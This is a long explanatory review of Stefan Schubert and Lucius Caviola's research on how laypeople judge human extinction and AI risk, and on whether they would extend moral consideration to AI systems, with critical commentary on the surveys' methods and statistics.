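# Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola on public attitudes toward AI risk and AI moral status

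## The two researchers, their joint work and the terms they use

Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola study moral judgment, particularly how people with no training in ethics think about questions that philosophers debate. One strand of their research concerns how bad laypeople think human extinction would be and how urgently they want society to prevent it. Another concerns whether people would give artificial intelligence (AI) systems moral consideration, meaning that they would count a system's interests for the system's own sake.

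Schubert and Caviola began the first strand, on risk, together. Earlier surveys had asked whether and when people expected humanity to die out, but Schubert, Caviola and Faber knew of no study of how bad laypeople would find it when they wrote *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Caviola has pursued the second strand, on AI moral status, with other co-authors. Both strands relate to Caviola's recurring interest in how far people extend moral concern beyond those close to them, to future generations, animals and possibly machines.

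### Training and posts

Schubert came to psychology from philosophy. He holds a doctorate in theoretical philosophy, according to *Affiliated Researchers*, a directory of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and a master's degree in political science, according to an undated biography, *Stefan Schubert*. After a postdoctoral post at the London School of Economics, he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. By March 2018 he had moved to a moral psychology lab at Oxford, according to 80,000 Hours' *Stefan Schubert on why it’s a bad idea to break the rules*. By June 2023 he was back at the London School of Economics as a researcher, according to his newsletter. He has since left. His profile at the Stockholm institute, also titled *Stefan Schubert*, listed him in July 2026 as an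 affiliated researcher employed by Effective Altruism Sverige, a Swedish organisation in the same movement.

Caviola is an experimental psychologist. He received his doctorate from Oxford in 2019 under Nadira Faber and Julian Savulescu, both of whom have written with him and Schubert. His thesis, *How we value animals* (Caviola, 2019), reported 18 studies with 8,218 participants on why people value animals less than humans. He then spent four years at Harvard with the psychologist Joshua Greene and two at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. As of November 2026, he is Assistant Professor in the Social Science of AI at the University of Cambridge, where he directs Cambridge Digital Minds, a research initiative on AI systems that may have minds.

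Both men are committed to causes related to their research. Caviola co-created Giving Multiplier, a donation platform that introduces people to effective giving and has raised more than $6 million for charities. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, Schubert said that he and his colleagues wanted to use what they learned about people's thinking in the shared project of creating a long-term future. These commitments are a reason to look closely at how the researchers worded their questions, but not to distrust the data, which the 2019 team made available along with the experimental materials.

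### Who wrote what

Although the two names often appear together, Schubert is not an author of any of the sixteen works listed under "Artificial Intelligence" on Caviola's publication list as of 2 December 2026. An older copy of the list, online in May 2026, gives some of the titles, including *Digital Sentience Skepticism*, by Ladak and Caviola, and *Subjective experience in AI systems*, a survey of AI researchers and the public by Dreksler, Caviola and five others.

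Schubert and Caviola co-wrote twelve works on the December list. Six are about effective altruism, three about ethics (the newest, from 2026, is with Berman), two about global catastrophic risk and one about animals. They share first authorship of the 2019 extinction paper, with Faber as third author. The three found that most laypeople think human extinction is bad, but not uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. Caviola did some of the later work on extinction without Schubert. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) is by Matthew Coleman, Caviola, Joshua Lewis and Geoffrey Goodwin.

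The largest share of Schubert and Caviola's joint work is about why people who want to help others do not do so more effectively. They brought this work together in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), an open-access book from Oxford University Press that uses psychological research to explain why the ideas of effective altruism can seem so counterintuitive. Their earlier papers on the subject include *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), whose title states its finding.

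A chapter with Savulescu and Faber, in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, concerns attitudes to future people. The researchers asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever needs the money most, in any country, and varied when the beneficiaries would live. Schubert reports in his summary of the chapter that participants leaned more towards the global charity the further in the future the beneficiaries lived. Because people might doubt that the United States will still exist, the researchers told some participants in a second study to assume that it would, 5 or 500 years from now. The effect shrank but did not go away. Distance in time also weakened favouritism towards participants' local community and towards their own family and its descendants. These results concern whom people favour among beneficiaries who live at the same time, not how much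 they care about the future. A fourth study addressed the latter and found that participants who put compatriots before foreigners were also more likely to put current people before future ones.

The joint paper closest to the question of AI moral status is about animals. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people put humans before animals because humans have more advanced minds or simply because they are human, a preference known as speciesism. Ordinary cases cannot separate the two reasons, because nearly all humans outdo nearly all animals in language, planning and moral reasoning. So the team ran six online studies, with 1,919 Americans after exclusions, that varied species and mental capacity separately. In the first, 250 people read about cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees with exactly the same capacities, then judged which of two patients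 should get a life-saving medicine when only one could have it. When both patients were at the higher of two capacity levels, 78% favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was at the higher level and the human at the lower, 66% still did. In a follow-up study with hypothetical chimpanzees at human level and beyond, the share who favoured a less capable human over a more capable chimpanzee fell to 53%, against 29% for the chimpanzee. Capacity therefore made some difference, but less than species did. The preference for humans was weaker against invented extraterrestrials. While 85% put humans before monkeys, 55% put them before members of an extraterrestrial species whose typical mental capacities match our own. None of the six studies included an AI system, and it is hard to guess from them whether people would treat a capable machine more like the monkey or more like the alien.

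### Terms

An *existential risk*, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically reducing humanity's potential. A collapse of civilisation with no recovery would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived. Schubert and Caviola's experiments deal only with extinction.

The term "existential risk" covers threats as different as nuclear war, synthetic biology and AI, and Schubert has argued against giving them equal weight. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagines two people who both put existential risk over the next 50 years at about 20%. Alice attributes nearly all of it to one threat, while Bob attributes it to four independent threats of 5% or 6% each. Schubert finds Alice more credible, even though Bob sounds more balanced, because serious existential threats seem to arise rarely and four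 at once would be a strange coincidence. He thinks that if near-term risk is high, it more likely comes from one or two threats, "AI and possibly synthetic biology". The argument depends on his hypothesis that a few threats account for most of the risk, and it gives no estimate of how large the risk is. It matters for interpreting the surveys because participants in the main 2019 experiments read about "a catastrophe" with no stated cause, so their answers show what they think of extinction but very little about what they think of AI.

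*Subjective experience* is the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. Dreksler, Caviola and their co-authors use it as the umbrella term in their survey. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for subjective experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being could be intelligent without being sentient. For example, a chess program can defeat any grandmaster, but it isn't sentient if nothing feels good or bad to it. The distinction also matters for *Humans first*, which varied language, self-awareness, planning and complex feelings such as grief. Participants in its first study learned that all the humans and chimpanzees were equally capable of pain and suffering, so the study tested the effect of a more advanced mind while holding sentience constant.

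Giving a being *moral consideration* means counting its interests for its own sake, at least to some degree, when making decisions that affect it. Someone who looks after a robot only to protect its resale value gives it no moral consideration. A being has *moral status* if it deserves such consideration. A survey can measure how much consideration people would give a being, but not how much it deserves, which is an ethical question.

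Consideration also comes in degrees, so people can give a being some of it but put a human first. A participant who gave the medicine to the human may still have valued the chimpanzee's life. Caviola and colleagues take this choice as a sign that the participant sees the human as morally more important. But they concede that partiality does not always reflect such a belief, since parents may put their own children first without believing that those children have a higher moral status.

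A *digital mind* is an AI or other computer-based system that has subjective experience, or that people discuss as possibly having it. The definition includes the second group because Caviola studies both whether advanced AI could deserve moral consideration and how people and institutions will respond to AI that seems conscious, whether or not it is.

### Methods

Much of the joint work consists of experiments with *random assignment*, in which chance decides which version of a question each participant reads. Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five conditions. A control group read about a catastrophe that kills people, and each of the other four groups read an altered version. In one of these, zebras replaced the humans. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more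 than luck would explain, the wording is the likely cause.

Excluding participants afterward can upset that balance. In one of the *Humans first* studies, participants judged whom a rescuer should feed, and the rescuer was a human for one group and a chimpanzee for the other. The team dropped 109 of 503 people, most often for misunderstanding the question or not paying attention. That left 226 in the human-rescuer group and 168 in the chimpanzee-rescuer group, which suggests the checks removed more people from the chimpanzee-rescuer group. The team rightly reran the analysis with everyone included, and got the same pattern.

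*Pre-registration* means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analyses on a dated record before they collect the data. This stops them from running many comparisons and then presenting the one that worked as the one they had planned. Caviola and colleagues pre-registered five of their six studies. They ran the sixth after finding, unexpectedly, that people favoured humans more strongly over monkeys than over extraterrestrials, even when the monkeys and extraterrestrials had the same capacities. They found the same result in the sixth study, but they call the idea of a specific bias against animals exploratory and allow that participants may just find a highly intelligent monkey harder to imagine than a highly intelligent alien.

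Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk are online platforms where volunteers take part in studies for pay; the *Humans first* participants earned between $0.60 and $0.85 each. A *representative sample* is one that researchers select or weight to match a population on traits such as age, sex and region. The British Prolific sample in the 2019 study was 35% female, compared with about half of the country's population. A percentage from such a panel may therefore differ considerably from the figure for Britain as a whole. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since all five groups came from the same pool, though an effect could still be larger or smaller among people who never join a panel. Schubert and colleagues checked for this in part by repeating the experiment with an American sample, and a shorter version of it with 196 Oxford students.

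## How laypeople judge human extinction and the risk from AI

### Parfit's comparison

The 2019 experiments build on a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was bigger. Schubert and colleagues changed "peace" to "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80%, so that participants would find humanity's recovery more plausible.

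The researchers call extinction *uniquely bad* if the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 20% adds 1.6 billion. In deaths alone, the first step is four times as large as the second. But only the second step prevents all future lives. Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's potential is at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If each of those counts as much as a life today, the second step is more than a million times worse than the first.

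Parfit's answer assumes that it is a loss if happy people never come into existence, which some ethical theories deny. It also depends on how likely survivors are to rebuild. Suppose a catastrophe kills 80% of people, the survivors have probability p of never rebuilding, and the future is worth V. The expected loss is then 6.4 billion lives plus pV, and going on to extinction adds a loss of 1.6 billion lives plus (1 − p)V. When V is very large, the step to extinction is worse only if p is below one half. Someone who expects civilisation never to recover from such a catastrophe could therefore care a great deal about the future and still find the step to near-extinction worse.

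### The 2019 experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber, who report a total sample of 2,507, first asked whether people think human extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 143 (78%) said it is. On seven-point scales, participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (an average of 6.0) and leaned towards funding that work ahead of areas such as education and health care (5.4). Participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse.

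Participants in the main experiments then ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then judged which difference was greater in terms of badness, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

The control group read the plain version. A second group read about zebras instead of humans, and a third about a catastrophe that sterilizes people without killing anyone. A fourth read the plain version with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, which explained that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. The fifth read that humanity, if it survives, will have a very long future without wars, crime or sadness. The table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who answered the second question.

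| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) | 24 of 65 (37%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) | not tested | not tested |
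| Utopia | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) | 63 of 82 (77%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

The counts are more reliable than the test statistics printed beside them. Schubert and colleagues print a chi-squared value of 30.30 for the utopia condition against control in Britain, but the counts give about 119. The counts give 30.30 for the reminder condition against control, so the two values were probably swapped in editing. The value for the British zebra condition is also wrong, as it is identical to the American one. Both errors make the effects look smaller than they were, so the conclusions stand.

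The American results follow the same order except for sterilisation, where the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The utopia effect is the largest in each of the three lay samples.

### Do people neglect the long term?

Schubert and colleagues offer two main explanations for the control result. People feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate death and suffering, which are nearly as great in a near-extinction as in extinction. People also fail to think about the long-term consequences unless prompted.

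The zebra and sterilisation versions test the first explanation by making the immediate harm less gripping. Both moved British answers in the predicted direction. But the zebra result could also have arisen because conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals as species that might disappear, while few people are used to thinking of humans that way. The sterilisation version avoids this problem, though its effect was weaker in the American sample.

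The reminder is the most direct test of neglect. It roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people had probably not considered the distant future. But half of the British participants who read it, and six in ten of the Americans, still found the step to near-extinction worse, so neglect can't be the whole explanation for them. The reminder also gave people information, not just a prompt to consider the future, since it mentioned the possibility of recovery and the control text did not. In the terms used above, it may have lowered p.

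The utopia text changed even more, making recovery certain, the future very long and life in it much happier. A participant who had already weighed an uncertain and mediocre future in the control version could reasonably answer differently here. The researchers acknowledge part of this. They say the utopia text both highlights the long term and makes it extraordinarily good, and they use the reminder to separate the two. But that comparison still doesn't separate the certainty of recovery from the quality of the future. The 77% is good evidence that people care about what the future would contain, but poor evidence about what they overlook when nobody describes the future to them.

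The comparison is also complicated because only people who gave the expected ranking were asked the second question. In the British sample, this excluded 44 of 257 people in the control group and 55 of 248 in the reminder group, which could have upset the balance between the groups. In the worst case, everyone excluded from the control group would have found extinction uniquely bad and nobody excluded from the reminder group would have. The shares would then be 37% and 39%, so the effect would nearly vanish but not reverse. The utopia share would still be 67%. Among the Oxford students, a third of the control group was excluded, so that group's 37% is particularly uncertain.

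Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful reflection might lead more people to see extinction as uniquely bad. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to hold this view. This is only a correlation, which the team calls suggestive.

People devoted to reducing existential risk have presumably thought about extinction more than most, so their answers could support the same idea. The team recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related social media groups. In the control group, which received no prompting, 24 of the 28 people who answered the second question found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers infer that this judgment may be a key motive for such work. But people could also adopt the judgment after joining the movement, since newcomers soon encounter Parfit's argument. This small sample shows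 a large difference from the general public but not what caused it.

### How high a priority?

People can think extinction is bad without putting its prevention ahead of hospitals and schools. Coleman and colleagues studied this in five surveys and experiments between July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and March 2024.

The median American in their first survey put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. The median Chinese respondent said 15%, though the two distributions did not differ significantly. An earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk had a median of 6%. The researchers also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median *required likelihood* was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Among the Americans, 71% gave a required likelihood above their own estimate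 of the risk, which implies that they did not think extinction likely enough for preventing it to be the top priority.

Yet 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Since 63% and 71% add up to 134%, at least a third of the sample must have given both answers. It is easy to agree with a statement about a single worthy cause, and many people may have meant only that extinction matters a lot.

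The results were different when the researchers asked another American sample, in March 2024, to rank eight social issues. Extinction ranked sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, the largest of the eight issues and larger than the 2.29 that would result if the ranks were spread evenly from first to eighth. Many participants must therefore have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

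Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question about the whole of humanity. This was meant to make the difference in scale obvious. If a 10% risk to the city is enough, that is 100,000 expected deaths, the same number as for a 0.00125% risk to 8 billion people.

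Participants lowered their required likelihood for extinction from a median of 20% to 9.5%, a much smaller drop than proportional reasoning would imply. The city question did not significantly increase the priority they gave to preventing extinction over health care, education and three other issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction prevention), the average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it.

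The other experiment taught participants expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on examples such as a volcano that is unlikely to erupt but would kill thousands, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. Their priorities were almost identical to those of an untrained group (−0.69 against −0.68). But the training unexpectedly lowered estimates of extinction risk, with a median of 5% among trained participants and 12% among the others. Anyone who accepted the lesson but also halved their estimate had less reason to give extinction a higher priority.

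The researchers think it plausible that people's priorities are relatively fixed and are not based on their stated beliefs about probability. They also say participants may have failed to apply the training to extinction, or already reasoned in roughly this way. People might also feel a stronger duty to relieve present suffering, or doubt that more money would reduce the risk.

The city experiment is weaker evidence for fixed priorities than it first appears. After it, 63% of participants still required a higher likelihood of extinction than they estimated before they would put extinction first, down from 75%. By their own standards, only about 12 in 100 people had gained a reason to put it first. If each of them had moved up one point on the priority scale, the average would have risen by 0.12. It rose by 0.10, an increase that chance could easily produce with 500 people per group. The experiment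 rules out a large effect but cannot distinguish a small one from none.

On the same scale, the control group in the city experiment leaned towards extinction prevention (0.54), while the control group in the training experiment two months later leaned towards current issues (−0.68). The samples may have differed, or the city experiment's participants may have been influenced by having just read about a risk that would kill everyone. If they were, people's priorities are less fixed than they seemed.

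### Views of AI in particular

None of these figures measures fear of AI. Coleman and colleagues gave AI as one example of what might cause extinction, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic, so a respondent who answered 5% might have been thinking only of nuclear war. The team recommends comparing general questions with questions about a single cause.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked about AI alone. The two political scientists ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group read none. In the last experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing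 existential catastrophe than immediate harm, and less likely to do so within ten years. But they thought the two would have about equally significant impacts if they occurred. As in the 2019 result, people did not treat extinction-level outcomes as uniquely severe, although a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to do so. The ten-year limit also matters, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 would call it unlikely.

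Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. One experiment found weak evidence that participants saw those harms as less serious, but the next, larger one did not. Both experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines, so they do not show whether years of such coverage affect which problems newspapers and legislators take up.

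People can also believe in a risk without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

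The authors, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public around everyday concerns, and the poor showing of messages about existential risk suits that strategy. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and cannot relate the risk to their own experience, but they did not test these explanations. The scores are only relative, so the existential messages may still have had an effect despite coming last. The abstract overstates the finding when it says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", since the theme came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. This fits the authors' view that abstraction is the problem, because such weapons also threaten enormous numbers of people but are much easier to picture. However,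 each theme had only three messages, so their wording could explain part of the difference.

By autumn 2026, worry about AI was widespread. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults held that view in a late-September AP-NORC poll, while 8% thought development was too slow.

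The exact percentages depend on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though many people chose a middle answer when one was available. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

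These polls are consistent with the low priority that people gave to extinction in 2024. A person can be somewhat concerned about a threat, put its probability at 5% and still want the government to fix health care first. When pollsters asked about concern, they did not make people choose between AI and other problems. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

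Opinion may have changed since Coleman and colleagues collected their data. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed (45% and 44%). The 5% median from July 2022 may therefore be too low for the American public today. Nobody has asked a representative sample to make Parfit's comparison with AI as the cause.

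### The cost of warning about unlikely risks

Public beliefs about such risks depend partly on whether experts speak up, and experts have a reason not to. If extinction has a 5% chance, someone who warns about it will probably look wrong. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they fear being blamed for alarmism and for wasting society's resources.

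In one study, Americans imagined being biologists who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Participants were less willing to recommend it if they had to give the warning under their own names than if they could stay anonymous (4.6 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale). In another study, the team compared a 1% chance of a storm killing 100 million people with a 99% chance of one killing a million. Participants feared more blame for warning about the unlikely storm, even though the expected deaths are almost equal (1 million and 990,000).

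The team also asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning society about risks from advanced AI. The researchers worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely but severe risk than a likely but moderate one, even though the question described both as equally important to prepare for. The scenarios were hypothetical, and researchers with careers at stake might be more cautious, or might feel a duty to speak out anyway. Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously. They also found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said from the start that the risk was unlikely.

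## Whether people would give AI systems moral consideration

The extinction surveys cover the danger AI may pose to people, but people may also have reason to protect AI systems if those systems can have experiences. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers whether they expect such systems to exist and how society should treat them. The team, which includes the philosophers David Chalmers and Jeff Sebo, ran the survey in May 2024 and knew of no earlier published comparison between the public and AI researchers in general.

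### What the public and AI researchers expect

Respondents read a broad definition of subjective experience that included perceiving sights and sounds as well as feeling pleasure and pain. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may be more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain, so forecasts of sentience alone could be lower.

Each respondent made forecasts in one of two ways. In the fixed-date version, they gave the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a certain year. In the fixed-probability version, they gave the year by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The table shows the median answers to the fixed-date version and the median probability that such an AI will never exist.

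| AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Exists by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Exists by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

In the fixed-probability version, both groups gave a median year of 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, the researchers' median was 2100 and the public's was 2075. The 90% dates don't fit the table, in which neither group puts the probability for 2100 anywhere near 90%. This is probably because the fixed-probability version did not let people answer "never". Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will never have experiences still had to name a year for a 90% chance, even though no year would match their view.

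Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The public's average probability for 2024 was 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave high figures while most people answered close to zero. The researchers' average was 12% and their median was 1%.

Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so people probably did not join because of a special interest in machine consciousness. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals in 2022, but few of them may work on the most advanced systems.

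The two groups differed more over what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. If members of the public who think such work requires subjective experience see an AI do it well, they would have to conclude that the AI has experiences or change their minds about what the work requires.

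### How much consideration, and of what kind

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. Someone with a 67% threshold who sees a 5% chance that today's systems have subjective experience would give them no consideration. Some philosophers propose a much lower threshold, arguing that a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions.

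The public's threshold is also higher than its 60% forecast for 2100. But the threshold was about confidence that a particular system has subjective experience, while the forecast was about whether any such AI will exist, so the gap does not mean that most people expect to withhold consideration all century.

The team then asked what responsibilities, protections and rights an AI system should have if respondents were confident that it had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups agreed that it should have responsibilities, such as answering for its actions and behaving honestly. Protections had the next most support, with more people agreeing than disagreeing that such an AI should receive respect, legal protection and the kind of care that people give to pets. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as citizenship and voting, and for computing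 rights such as maintenance and access to energy. Computing rights had more support from the public than from the researchers (49% against 35%).

The popular responsibilities mostly protect other people from the system, so this order does not simply measure concern for AI. Both groups were largely divided on the question closest to moral consideration, which was whether society should protect the welfare of these systems for their own sake. Support for protecting AI welfare was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

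Many people would prefer that AI with subjective experience not be created. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it and 31% disagreed. Only 17% of researchers agreed, while 59% disagreed. Public support for a government ban was lower, with 31% in favour and 41% opposed. Each respondent saw a random seven of fourteen such statements, so each percentage comes from about half of the sample.

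People could oppose building these systems out of concern for the AI or for humanity, since 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which concern explains the support for restrictions. Their finding that 85% of the public wanted developers to start implementing safeguards now is ambiguous in the same way, because the statement did not specify whom the safeguards would protect.

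### Scepticism about human-like machines

Respondents to the 2024 survey could imagine any kind of AI. Ladak and Caviola instead described future systems that behave, look and function exactly like humans, and asked how conscious these would be. Their preprint, first titled *Digital Sentience Skepticism* (2025) and now *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, reports a main experiment and four supplementary ones, with 3,455 participants in total. On average, participants rated even the most advanced AI about as conscious as an ant, and far less so than a chimpanzee or a human.

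People attributed more consciousness to the AI if they formed an emotional connection with it, if experts said it was conscious, if it had a physical body or if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came when the AI had begun as a human and gradually become artificial, keeping its memories and other psychological traits. People thus seem to care about a being's history as well as its abilities, much as they cared about species in *Humans first*.

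People put the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100 at 60%, but rate an AI indistinguishable from a human as barely more conscious than an ant. These results are compatible because a person can expect that someone will eventually build a conscious machine by some unknown method, and still doubt that a particular machine is conscious just because it acts human. The two questions also use different scales, one for the likelihood of consciousness and the other for its degree.

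The ant comparison describes the average, but for the more advanced systems, many people gave very low ratings and others gave very high ones. The main weakness of these experiments is that participants only imagined the encounter. A person who spends years with such a machine may judge it differently from someone who reads a description and knows from the first line that it is artificial.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), a Sentience Institute team tested whether people would care about an AI if they believed it could feel. In one experiment, 256 Americans read about an AI with or without sentience, then answered questions about how people should treat it and how much of a threat it posed. Another experiment used the same procedure but varied the AI's autonomy. The team found that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. Each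 experiment had different participants, so this comparison is less secure than the effect of either trait. The comparison also depends on how vividly the researchers described each trait.

People who believe an AI is sentient may still not give it equal concern. Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis, Loughnan and Wilks use the term "substratism" for the tendency to value AI less because it is made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. In *Substratism* (2026), they developed a scale to measure this bias over five studies with 2,129 participants. According to a summary quoted in *Word*, a mailing-list post about the term, participants preferred to protect one biological human over roughly 1,000 digital ones. They made the same choice for pigs. People who scored higher on the scale also gave less money to a charity for the welfare of sentient AI. But choosing one biological human over 1,000 digital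 ones does not isolate a bias against silicon, because someone without that bias who doubts that digital humans can feel anything would make the same choice.

### Harming an AI for money

How people treat an AI may differ from what they say about it. *Moral Concern for AI* reports the results of the AI Harm Game, in which 498 Americans played three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round they could take a small bonus by harming the AI, which then produced a vivid simulation of suffering. If they gave up the bonus, it expressed gratitude. The paper appears to be a retitled version of *Reluctance to Harm AI*, a 2025 preprint by Allen, Lewis and Caviola that PRISM lists among Caviola's works on its page about a podcast interview with him.

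Participants generally doubted that AI can suffer, yet on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the 3 rounds. Someone who cared only about the money would have harmed it in all three. The choices were not random, although the average is close to the 1.5 that coin tosses would produce. Participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, women and older people were less willing, and willingness fell in later rounds.

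It is less clear that people refrained for the AI's sake. Reading simulated suffering is unpleasant, and a small bonus may not be worth it. Participants might also have wanted to feel kind, or to look kind to the researchers. The decline over the rounds fits any of these explanations, because people who chose harm in the first round then saw what the response was like to read. A larger bonus, or an AI that showed no reaction, would help separate concern for the AI from discomfort.

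People can also become attached to an AI without deciding that it has a mind. Will, Mitch and colleagues, who edit the Digital Minds Newsletter with Caviola, summarise research by Manoli and others, which found that heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion chatbot, formed deep attachments to the AI but resisted attributing fully human qualities to it. Surveys with questions only about consciousness would miss this attachment.

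### Changing minds through conversation

In 2024, Allen and Caviola tested whether a short conversation with GPT-4o could change people's views. Participants first rated how capable a chimpanzee and a hypothetical digital human were of suffering, and how bad harming each would be compared with harming a typical human, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of the two beings. Participants wrote down their reasoning about it and spent four rounds discussing with GPT-4o whether harming it would be as bad as harming a typical person. The conversation raised participants' concern for digital humans.

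The result suggests that people's views on this are not yet firm, which is unsurprising when few have had a reason to think about it. It is weak evidence of which way opinion will move, since a model that argued against digital minds might be just as persuasive. Participants also knew what the conversation was about, and some may have moved the slider because they sensed that the researchers expected them to.

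*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that such changes can persist. In the experiment, one group talked with a chatbot about immoral scenarios, while a control group talked about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Views about digital humans could be more or less durable, because people have much less everyday experience to check them against.

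### Why surveys give such different percentages

Other teams have published figures that seem to contradict the 5% median. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021. The institute reports that in 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that 67% of 300 people attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo news release that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

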